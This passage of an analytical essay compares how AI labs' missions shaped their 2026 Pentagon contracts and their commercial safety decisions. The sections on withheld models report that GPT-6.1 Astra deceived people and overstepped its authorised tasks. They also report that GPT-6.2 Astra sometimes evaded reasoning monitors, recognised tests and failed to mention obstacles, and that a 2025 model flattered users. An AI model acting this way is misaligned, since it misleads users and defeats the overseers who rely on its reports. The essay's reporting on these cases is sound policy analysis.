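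Early 2026 therefore comes close to the comparison that a test of missions needs, in which labs with different missions face one demand.

| Company | Stated mission, in brief | Answer | Date in 2026 | Known limits on use | Who can enforce them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible AI for humanity's long-term benefit | Refused | 26 February | No mass surveillance of Americans and no fully autonomous weapons, even where lawful | The Pentagon, on trust, because Anthropic cannot see how it uses Claude |
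| OpenAI | AGI that benefits all of humanity | Accepted, with added clauses | 27 February, amended 2 March | Limits on surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions, largely as existing law defines them | OpenAI, through its safety stack, its cleared staff and its right to terminate |
| Google | Responsible AI that benefits humanity | Accepted | 28 April | Advisory wording on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons | The Pentagon, since Google reportedly has no veto |
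| xAI (SpaceX) | Understanding the true nature of the universe | Accepted | By 23 February, and again on 1 May | None known | The Pentagon |
| Microsoft | Empowering people and organisations to achieve more | Accepted | 1 May | Unpublished | Unknown |
| Amazon | Being the most customer-centric company | Accepted | 1 May | Unpublished | Unknown |
| Nvidia | Chiefly a chipmaker, with no mission about safety | Accepted | 1 May | Unpublished | Unknown |
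| Reflection | Building powerful open models | Accepted | 1 May | Unpublished | Unknown |

### The talks before the deals

In mid-February, Claude was the only one of the four labs' models on the Pentagon's classified networks. The other three labs served unclassified systems, where they had lifted their ordinary safeguards, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). One source told Axios that "any lawful use" hardly mattered there because people were using the models to make PowerPoint slides. It mattered much more on classified networks, where the armed forces plan operations and develop weapons.

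xAI gave way first. It told the Pentagon that it accepted all lawful uses at any level of classification, and by 23 February it had signed, as Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported. The company did not comment, and nobody has reported any limits in its contract. A source said OpenAI was "not close to getting a deal".

Two days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, phoned Altman, and within a day they had a rough framework, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained*. OpenAI announced its agreement on 27 February, hours after Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

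OpenAI already had a fair amount of defence work. Besides the DARPA competition and the July 2025 award, it had agreed to put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, which three million military and civilian staff can use (OpenAI, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). It also had a $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command, the Pentagon's cyberwarfare branch. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* describes this as OpenAI's largest public payment from the federal government.

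OpenAI says it had stayed out of classified work because its safeguards were not ready, which would be evidence that its mission constrained it. But the framework for the deal was drafted in a day, which suggests that the timing had more to do with Anthropic's troubles than with engineering. Altman called the deal "definitely rushed".

### OpenAI's first text, clause by clause

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three red lines and the contract clauses meant to protect them. The red lines completely prohibit using OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores, but the contract is more qualified.

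Its opening clause lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", which is the term that Anthropic refused.

The weapons clause bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Likewise, the clause covers high-stakes decisions only if they already need a human's approval under the same rules. Another sentence cites a 2023 Pentagon directive and requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous systems before deployment.

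For intelligence work, the Pentagon must handle "private information" in line with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, two intelligence statutes, its own directives and Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence gathering. It may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The adjective implies that monitoring under some constraint is acceptable. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that such language is "designed to allow optionality for leadership", according to Glover (2026), in *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*

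The final clause excludes domestic law enforcement, except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the military's role in policing, and other laws.

These clauses mostly bar a use only where some other rule already bars it. If a use is legal, a contract that bars it "where the law forbids it" still allows it, whereas a flat ban would not. This matters for fully autonomous weapons because no law prohibits the Pentagon from using them in war, as US Senator Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon decides what is appropriate.

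Such a clause still makes an illegal act a breach of contract, so OpenAI could in principle terminate without waiting for a court to rule on the government's conduct. The clause would be much stronger if it froze today's rules, because Hegseth could otherwise loosen the directive himself. OpenAI says the contract does freeze them, but in the published clauses, only the reference to the weapons directive specifies a version, and that sentence concerns testing. The wording on human control has no date. OpenAI may have frozen the rules in an unpublished part of the contract.

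The wording also determines who interprets the limits. Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself, whereas OpenAI defined its limits by laws and policies that the Pentagon interprets. If OpenAI and the Pentagon disagreed about a use, OpenAI's remedy might come months or years afterward.

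### The additions of 2 March

Critics soon noticed that the first text protected only "private information". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the location, browsing and financial records agencies buy from data brokers were still "up for grabs". Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that agencies can legally buy such data, and analysing enough of it with AI could amount to mass surveillance.

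OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, told a questioner that the Pentagon has "no legal authority" to obtain or analyse commercial data at scale. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) showed that this was false, at least on the Pentagon's reading of the law. The Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' phone locations without a warrant, with its lawyers' approval.

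Altman went back to Michael, and OpenAI announced two new sentences in the deal on 2 March. Under the first, consistent with applicable laws, the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. In the second, the Pentagon accepts that this rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. Altman admitted that announcing the original deal so fast had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

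The new sentences are better than the old ones because they mention purchased data and omit the words "unconstrained" and "mass". Most of the objections concern "intentionally" and "deliberately". EFF, a digital rights group, points out that the government has long said it collects Americans' communications only incidentally while watching foreigners. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, adds that the government uses "surveillance" to mean collecting data, not searching data it already holds. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept that these terms were "no guardrail at all". Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so he is not neutral, but Laperruque's point doesn't depend on him.

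In response to critics, the Pentagon says it has "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called illegal, according to DW. An official told Axios that the new language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". If the Pentagon sincerely regards such surveillance as illegal, it gives up nothing by agreeing to a ban. But it is unclear whether the Pentagon counts buying records of a million people's movements and analyzing them with AI as surveillance.

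Laperruque calls the exclusion of intelligence agencies meaningful, but asks whether another part of the Pentagon could run a task on their behalf. The exclusion may also be temporary, as Mulligan said she would want to work with the NSA under the right safeguards. It would not clearly cover Cyber Command, even though the same general, Paul Nakasone, used to lead both Cyber Command and the NSA. He now sits on OpenAI's board.

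### Whether technical controls beat contract words

OpenAI defends its agreement mainly by pointing to its control of the technology rather than to the agreement's wording. It argues that this control gives the agreement more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. Its models run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as drones. OpenAI operates the safety systems, including classifiers it can update to detect forbidden uses, and engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work alongside the military. It says other labs removed safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies.

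This is partly fair as a criticism of Anthropic, since Claude Gov's monitor cannot block a request. A working classifier could stop a forbidden use as it happens, which no contract clause can do. Tillipman, who is otherwise critical of the deal, thinks the safety stack may be its most meaningful protection.

Mulligan also described the dispute differently. According to Glover, she wrote that the Pentagon was happy to let OpenAI train its models however it liked and refuse whatever it liked, as long as it did not try to govern military operations through a usage policy. On this view, Anthropic fought over the usage policy, which was the least useful safeguard.

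The critics reply that the danger lies in the cloud. An unnamed source told The Verge that mass surveillance practically has to run there because it needs so much data. Much of the work before a strike, such as identifying and tracking a target, can also run there. A cloud-only rule keeps OpenAI's models out of the drone itself, but Understanding AI observes that today's largest models would hardly fit in one anyway.

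A classifier can also miss a surveillance programme that the customer has divided into small tasks. If an agency splits the work among many copies of a model, each copy may have too little context to recognise it as surveillance. OpenAI's engineers might notice, but reporting a classified programme could end their careers or expose them to prosecution.

The safety stack also clashes with the opening clause. If a classifier blocks a lawful use, the Pentagon can argue that the contract entitles it to that use. In a January memo, Hegseth told the department to choose models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which Tillipman reads as covering technical refusals as well as contract terms. Altman told staff he hoped that having the best models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". The protection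 therefore depends on OpenAI staying ahead of its rivals. He expected at least one of them, probably xAI, to tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want."

### What the contract papers revealed

OpenAI's claims about its safety stack became harder to assess in September 2026, when Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that one version of the contract called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document that both OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted a contract version with the same number.

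OpenAI denies agreeing to the clause. It says the Pentagon proposed the clause in a draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the signed contract omits it. The government's lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after Biddle contacted OpenAI. None of the released papers is marked as a draft.

Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon at some point asked for a model that refused less, which is hard to reconcile with Mulligan's claim that it "was not asking us to modify how our models behave". She may have meant only the late February talks. If OpenAI rejected the clause, that refusal is some of the best evidence in its favour, because it came in private, weeks before any public outcry. If the lawyer's first answer was right, OpenAI had promised to weaken the safeguard it now relies on.

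The papers support OpenAI on another point. An amendment dated 27 February provides for company engineers inside the military, including at combatant commands, which direct operations. But their stated job is to help the government install and use the system, so they are at least as much support staff as inspectors. The amendment also has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The Intercept found no such section in the papers on Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for those companies' classified agreements, which could contain one.

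In response to the reporting, OpenAI said its signed agreement still contained all three red lines. It described the first as a ban on "mass domestic surveillance", which is narrower than the wording it announced in March.

### One analysis under three sets of terms

Purchased location data shows what the different wordings would do. Laperruque cites US Special Operations Command's purchase of location records from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of the users were American, the data covered about 980,000 Americans. Suppose an officer with similar records makes one of three lawful requests to a model.

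| Request | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's first text | OpenAI's amended text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a profile of every American in the data, with home, workplace and places of worship | Barred | Probably allowed, if bought data is not "private information" | Barred on a plain reading, unless searching data already held is not "surveillance" |
| Search all 98 million records for a foreign network, including the Americans' records | Probably allowed as foreign intelligence, unless it also profiles the Americans | Allowed | Probably allowed, because the Americans are not the deliberate target |
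| Follow one American suspect for a month | Allowed, because it is not "mass" surveillance | Allowed | Barred on a plain reading |

The first request is the kind of lawful analysis that Amodei objected to when he refused the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI's original wording probably would not have prevented it. The amended wording should prevent it, if the words are interpreted as an ordinary reader would understand them.

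Read literally, the amended text is stricter on the third request than Anthropic's terms, because it forbids deliberately tracking even one American. But the Pentagon is unlikely to have granted OpenAI a stricter limit days after refusing Anthropic a looser one. It more likely interprets "consistent with applicable laws" as permitting whatever the law permits, in which case the amended text might allow the first request too.

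OpenAI's exclusion of intelligence agencies would bar the Defense Intelligence Agency from making any of these requests, but it would not apply to Special Operations Command, which is not an intelligence agency.

OpenAI is better placed to enforce its restrictions, at least in principle, because a classifier in its safety stack might catch the first request, which Anthropic would never see. An officer who split the job into 980,000 questions, each about a single phone, would be much harder to catch.

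Anthropic's negotiations reportedly failed over this kind of data. According to Understanding AI, The Atlantic reported that the Pentagon had agreed to drop loopholes such as "as appropriate" but still wanted to analyse bulk data on Americans, including their movements and card payments. Michael said Anthropic's language would have stopped staff from searching LinkedIn. Three days after the talks collapsed, the Pentagon agreed to wording for OpenAI that explicitly mentions purchased data. Either that wording restricts the Pentagon less than it appears to, or the Pentagon objected more to Anthropic than to the restriction.

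### Google's two decisions

By 2026 Google had rebuilt the military business it had cut back after the Maven protests. It won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in December 2022. Its Gemini chatbot powered GenAI.mil when the platform opened in December 2025, ten months after Google deleted its pledge on weapons and surveillance.

Google extended its Pentagon contract to classified networks for "any lawful government purpose" on 28 April 2026, a day after hundreds of its employees had urged it to refuse. *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* (The Next Web, 2026) noted that the text is classified and that the first account of it came from a single anonymous source. A Pentagon official then confirmed the "lawful use" language to the Washington Examiner.

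The reported limits in Google's deal are weaker than OpenAI's. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* quotes wording under which the Pentagon "should not" use the system to conduct mass surveillance at home or to run autonomous weapons unless there is "appropriate human oversight". "Should not" is advisory, whereas OpenAI's contract uses "shall not". None of the reported terms define appropriate oversight, and the condition may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, which would permit mass surveillance under human supervision. The government can also ask Google to adjust its safety settings. According to Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), Google has no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

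Google defends the deal by saying that giving the government access to its commercial models, on industry-standard terms, is "a responsible approach to supporting national security". It lists logistics, translation, cybersecurity and fleet maintenance among the work it supports, and says it remains committed to the consensus that AI should not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without human oversight. This is a good argument for selling Gemini to the Pentagon but a weak one for the deal's terms, because none of the listed work requires permission for every lawful use.

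Google had made a different choice two months earlier. It had advanced in a $100 million Pentagon contest to build technology that would let commanders direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice, but on 11 February it told the government that it was withdrawing. Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing", but records that Bloomberg reviewed showed that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review.

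The two decisions are consistent if Google distinguishes between supplying a general tool and building a weapon, which is roughly what its 2018 principles did. Google deleted that rule a year before it withdrew from the contest, but its reviewers apparently still reached the result the rule would have required, perhaps because the people and procedures behind it remained.

The withdrawal is also unusually good evidence of motive, because Google didn't announce it and gave a bland excuse, so it wasn't trying to earn public credit. However, Google may have feared a leak and another staff revolt. It also gave up little, since the whole prize, which it might not have won, was about 0.04% of the $240 billion in orders it was advertising in April.

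The ethics review kept Google from designing a weapon but did little to keep its models out of related military work, so the distinction may not protect anyone. On a classified network, the Pentagon could use Gemini to help plan a drone operation or choose its targets, and Google would probably not know.

Other labs set different limits in what appears to be the same contest. Axios reported in February that xAI was the only leading lab bidding outright. OpenAI's part was limited to turning spoken commands into digital instructions, and it would not control drones, integrate weapons or select targets. In this case the three labs' caution did match how much their missions emphasize safety, with Google the most cautious and xAI the least.

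### The agreements of 1 May

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" of their technology on classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. OpenAI and SpaceX already had classified deals, and the new agreements widened use from military scenarios to everyday operations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026).

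The Pentagon said it wanted a variety of suppliers so that it would not depend on any one of them, which is sensible, particularly after a dispute with the only lab on its classified networks. Having more suppliers also weakens each one's bargaining position, because the Pentagon can more easily replace a company that objects to a use. Officials reportedly hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections.

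These agreements are weak evidence of how missions affect companies' decisions. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle mainly sell cloud services and Nvidia sells chips, so a term about how the military uses AI models may have mattered less to them. Reflection had not publicly released a model when Warren wrote to Hegseth in July. She asked him whether all eight companies had the same terms, whether any had got narrower language than Anthropic was offered, and whether OpenAI's wording had changed since February. The Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing beyond the phrase about lawful use.

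### What the comparison supports

The first three labs to answer responded in line with their missions. xAI, whose mission does not mention safety, accepted the term with no known limits. OpenAI accepted it but bargained for clauses and technical controls, and Anthropic refused. If missions made no difference, the labs would probably have given more similar answers to such a powerful customer.

Google doesn't fit the pattern, because its mission stresses responsibility about as much as Anthropic's does and more than OpenAI's, yet its reported terms are weaker than OpenAI's. The wording of a mission is evidently a poor guide to what a company will sign. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every lab. If the Pentagon did so, Google could have had firmer terms but did not insist on them.

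It is also unclear how much of OpenAI's caution came from its mission. OpenAI secured the strongest language on surveillance only after users, staff and commentators attacked the first version. In the earlier inequality, that is better evidence for R, the damage to its reputation, than for M, its leaders' commitment. The cloud-only rule and OpenAI's control of the safety stack were there from the start, so they are better evidence for M, although a company also has commercial reasons to keep its models on servers it controls.

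The labs bargained from unequal positions. Anthropic was already established on classified networks, so it had the most to lose but also the most reason to think the Pentagon needed it. OpenAI and xAI were trying to get onto those networks, and a rival's expulsion gave them an opportunity. Google had a much larger government cloud business to protect.

The answers were also not independent. xAI signed after the Pentagon had threatened Anthropic, and OpenAI signed just after the government had carried out the threat. Google and the rest had two months to study the consequences. One official acknowledged in February that the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for the other talks. A lab that gave way in April may have cared as much as Anthropic did but known more about what refusing would lead to. Google's two decisions also fit this explanation, since it left the drone contest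 before the designation and signed the classified deal after it.

The sequence also gives some evidence on the argument that refusing is pointless because a rival will sell instead. The Pentagon found a willing rival within hours, but putting the rival's product to work took longer. Defence officials had admitted that replacing Claude would be very difficult, and the military's version of ChatGPT did not go live for unclassified work until 31 August, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

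Anthropic's refusal probably helped improve OpenAI's terms. It drew public attention to bulk data on Americans, and within days OpenAI had to address the subject in its contract. The refusal apparently did not have the same effect on Google's contract, whose reported wording eight weeks later was looser.

This evidence is only suggestive, because there are just four leading labs and their contracts are mostly secret. The classified agreements of Google and xAI, which The Intercept was still seeking in September, would show whether those companies asked for limits and failed to get them, or never asked.

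## Commercial decisions in which safety and revenue pulled apart

Most of a lab's customers are businesses and private users, who cannot declare it a security risk. The pressure in civilian business comes mainly from the lab's own need for income. The lab has to decide when to release a model, whom to sell to, whose investment to accept and how much computing power to give its safety researchers. These decisions are harder to interpret than a refusal to the Pentagon, because a cautious choice can also be good business.

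### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

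Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra cost OpenAI sales of a better model, but only for some weeks. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reported that OpenAI had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. OpenAI still had plenty of new products to sell, because GPT-6 Astra had come out the same month as the cancellation, and two sister models, Sol and Luna, had followed a week before it. In November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

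The best rival explanation is that GPT-6.1 Astra was a bad product. Companies that give an AI agent a day's work do not want it to lie about the result or open applications without permission. OpenAI also had legal reasons to be careful, because the attorneys general could question its directors about the July Hugging Face break-in.

Still, OpenAI has not always let safety concerns stop a product. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. Some of its expert testers had said beforehand that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in small trials liked it. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In the 2026 case, it acted on the warning before release. This suggests that its procedures have improved, although it also had a stronger commercial reason to act in 2026, because disobedience, unlike flattery, does not please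 customers even in the short run.

OpenAI seems to have required its next models to behave about as well as GPT-6 Astra, which is a useful but modest standard. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles such as a missing file. According to the system card, OpenAI's published safety report on the model, GPT-6.2 Astra was also sometimes better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, and it showed more signs of recognising tests, which makes passing them less reassuring.

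### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access to about a dozen large companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were to use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar.

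By limiting access to chosen organisations, Anthropic gave up potential income from everyone else. It offered those organisations up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output, five times the price of its best public model at the time. The company said that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. If so, the decision must be explained by its mission or self-interest, since no public commitment can explain it.

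Self-interest explains much of Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Mythos. The model was expensive to run, and Anthropic later admitted to investors that it had underestimated how much computing power it would need (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). A company short of chips has to ration its best model. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell is also effective advertising, and restricting access makes the model harder for competitors to copy. If criminals had used Mythos to shut down hospitals, the damage to Anthropic's reputation could have exceeded anything it earned from the model.

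Anthropic chose Mythos customers by what they would repair, which a shortage of chips does not explain. A seller that only wanted to ration access could have raised the price until demand fell, and banks, hedge funds and software firms would have paid. The concern about liability fits Anthropic's choice better. OpenAI had a similar concern, since in the same month it limited GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model with fewer refusals for security work, to vetted users. Because two labs with different missions imposed similar restrictions, Anthropic's mission may better explain how much it restricted access than why it did so.

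### Chinese customers and Gulf investors

Anthropic's terms had long excluded customers in China, but Chinese companies could still use Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. On 5 September 2025 Anthropic barred any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries it does not serve. A Singapore firm that is 60% owned by a Beijing company, for example, loses access.

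An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Anthropic's annualized revenue was then a little over $5 billion, so a loss of $200 million to $300 million would be about 4% to 6% of it. The Pentagon contract that Anthropic risked five months later was a much smaller share of its revenue.

Anthropic argued that Chinese law can require firms to share data and cooperate with the intelligence services wherever they operate. It also feared that these firms would use Claude for distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. The second reason is plainly commercial as well as security-related. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI had blocked API access from China in 2024, so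 some kind of restriction was normal in the industry.

The competitive motive does not explain why the rule is so broad. It covers Chinese-owned retailers and game studios that were never going to build a rival to Claude. A company worried only about copying could have barred AI developers and kept its other customers. The rule's breadth fits better with Amodei's view that democracies must stay ahead, but it also pleased officials in Washington who wanted tighter controls on technology for China.

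In 2024, when the bankrupt exchange FTX was selling its stake in Anthropic, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. In July 2025, WIRED published an internal message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar.

Amodei conceded that the decision would probably enrich dictators, and wrote that he was "not thrilled about it". But he thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without that money Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier. He wrote that never letting a bad person profit from the company's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". He wanted purely financial investments that gave the investors no control. He also foresaw that the prospect of further money could give them some soft power. He proposed to take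 what Anthropic could get without conditions, and to hold firm if the investors asked for more in return.

Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined a $13 billion funding round that Anthropic announced on 2 September 2025, three days before the company barred Chinese-owned customers. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026.

Anthropic's policies of barring Chinese-owned customers and accepting Gulf investment can be reconciled. Selling Claude to a company gives it a capability, while accepting its money gives it a share of the profits, and Amodei could consistently think the first more dangerous. But this reasoning is convenient for Anthropic, since barring the customers cost it a few hundred million dollars and refusing Gulf money might have cost it many billions.

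The message is unusually good evidence because Amodei wrote it for employees, not for the public. In the earlier inequality, it suggests that M, the weight Anthropic's leaders put on the mission, was above zero but smaller than V, the gain from taking the money. Amodei would presumably answer that the mission gave reasons both to take the money and to refuse it, because in his view a safety lab that falls behind can achieve very little. The message doesn't establish which consideration moved him, but it does show that he thought Anthropic could no longer keep to its earlier refusal.

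### The promise of a fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out, within four years, how to control AI much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. This was one of the most concrete safety promises any lab had made, because OpenAI committed a specific share of the industry's scarcest resource.

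OpenAI's promise was less generous than it sounded because the 20% applied to the computing power it had in 2023, not to what it would buy later. If it had 100 units that year and doubled its total annually, the team's 20 units would be only 2.5% of the 800 units OpenAI owned three years later. The promise also left open whether the team would get a fifth of the machines throughout or the equivalent amount spread over four years.

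OpenAI apparently did not keep even the less demanding version of its promise. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, that the company had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and had never come close to providing 20%. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month. He wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after creating it and moved the remaining members to other groups.

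OpenAI had reasons besides sales. Chips were very scarce, and its managers may have doubted that the team's research needed so many. The team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and lost his influence when Altman returned. But a promise of a fixed share matters only when the resource is scarce. This looks like a clear failure of a public commitment to constrain a lab. The theory predicts this kind of failure, because outsiders could not see how OpenAI allocated its chips and no one had the power to penalise it.

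### Releases before safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and presented it as its most capable model. The company had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish safety reports on its most powerful new models. It published the first report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a short model card, on 16 April, about three weeks after the public began using the model. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul.

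Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the March release was experimental. This defence has some merit, because Google said it had tested the model before releasing it, so the fault lay in reporting and not necessarily in safety. But people could use the experimental model as easily as a finished one. If a company can postpone a report by calling its release experimental, the promise to report does not constrain when it releases a model, and the report is missing at release, when it would be most useful.

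xAI missed a more definite deadline. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and said it would revise it within three months. The date passed on 10 May without a final version. On 9 July it released Grok 4, its strongest model, without a safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly called this irresponsible. xAI published both the final framework and a model card on 20 August, more than three months after its own deadline and six weeks after the release.

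Skipping the paperwork gained each company time in a market where a leading model may keep its place for only a few weeks. It saved little money, since a short report costs almost nothing. A shortage of staff is a plausible alternative explanation, particularly at xAI, but a company with enough people to launch a model can usually spare a few to write up its tests. OpenAI is open to a related criticism because it released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, on the grounds that the model was not at the frontier.

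### What Anthropic told its investors

Investors can sue over a false or misleading prospectus, so Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to check every claim in the company's. American law gives companies some protection for honest forecasts that turn out wrong, but not in an initial public offering. A company going public therefore tends to warn about everything and promise very little, which makes its warnings weak evidence of what it will do. Admissions that make the shares less attractive, or the company less admirable, are stronger evidence.

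Anthropic's IPO filing contains about 69,800 words of warnings, by Mills's count, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing. The warnings include possible existential risks to humanity. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the harms appear only as possible costs to Anthropic. Anthropic also warns that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

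Part of Chakravorti's complaint would apply to any prospectus, since a prospectus exists to protect investors. Delaware law requires public benefit corporations to report separately and periodically on how they have served the people their conduct affects. Chakravorti adds that Anthropic's disclosures in those reports describe effort rather than results. A list of what the company gave up for its mission would be more useful for judging whether the mission constrains it.

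#### Mission and profit

Anthropic reminds investors on the cover of its prospectus that it has a duty to balance their interests with other interests, but does not say which come first. OpenAI once went further, telling investors in the operating agreement of its earlier for-profit company that the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit, and advising them to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Since OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, the mission has taken precedence only on safety and security matters.

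Ortutay reports that Anthropic has promised at least 5% of its shares to a fund for the public benefit, and that the founders will give away four-fifths of their wealth. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing, 5% would be worth $75 billion. These pledges determine how people spend the profits but don't restrict how the company earns them. They might even strengthen the case for a lucrative deal, because a higher share price would make the fund worth more.

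Google's example suggests some caution about ethical statements in a prospectus. The company featured its motto, "Don't Be Evil", when it sold shares in 2004, but the motto was not legally binding, and critics have accused Google of abandoning it.

Anthropic says its corporate structure is consistent with a "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility", so safety is part of its pitch to investors. Mowshowitz thinks the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible.

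#### Automating AI research

On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to build AI that helps to build better AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. According to Nolan, Anthropic also states that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". A misaligned model could undermine that research or introduce flaws into its successors, and the company warns that it may become less able to measure how well aligned its models are.

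Anthropic had described the same process as a danger to society four months earlier. In June 2026 its policy chief, Marina Favaro, and its co-founder Jack Clark wrote in an essay that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, so that alignment research could keep up. *Anthropic：高昂的计算成本是推动IPO的主因*, a Chinese news report by 杨, notes that on the same day the company's president, Daniela Amodei, told a conference that public markets suited a business that needs as much capital as training AI models does. Some observers dismissed the essay as marketing.

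The essay and the business plan are consistent if Anthropic believes that stopping alone is useless. Favaro and Clark warned that whoever continued while others paused might take the lead, and that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos. But then the mission does not stop Anthropic from doing what it fears most, and at best leads it to ask for a rule that would stop everyone.

#### Slowing down alone

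Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. But on 30 November, 11 days after its shares began trading, the company announced the six-week delay to its next model and the 14-day research wait without any such arrangement. This was slightly more than it had led investors to expect, which supports Mowshowitz's suspicion that the prospectus understates the company's willingness to bear costs for safety.

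A six-week delay could cost Anthropic nearly $800 million, assuming the new model would raise revenue by a tenth. Third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion comes to about $1.3 billion a week, so each week without the model would cost about $130 million. The six-week total would be more than a year of sales to Chinese-owned companies.

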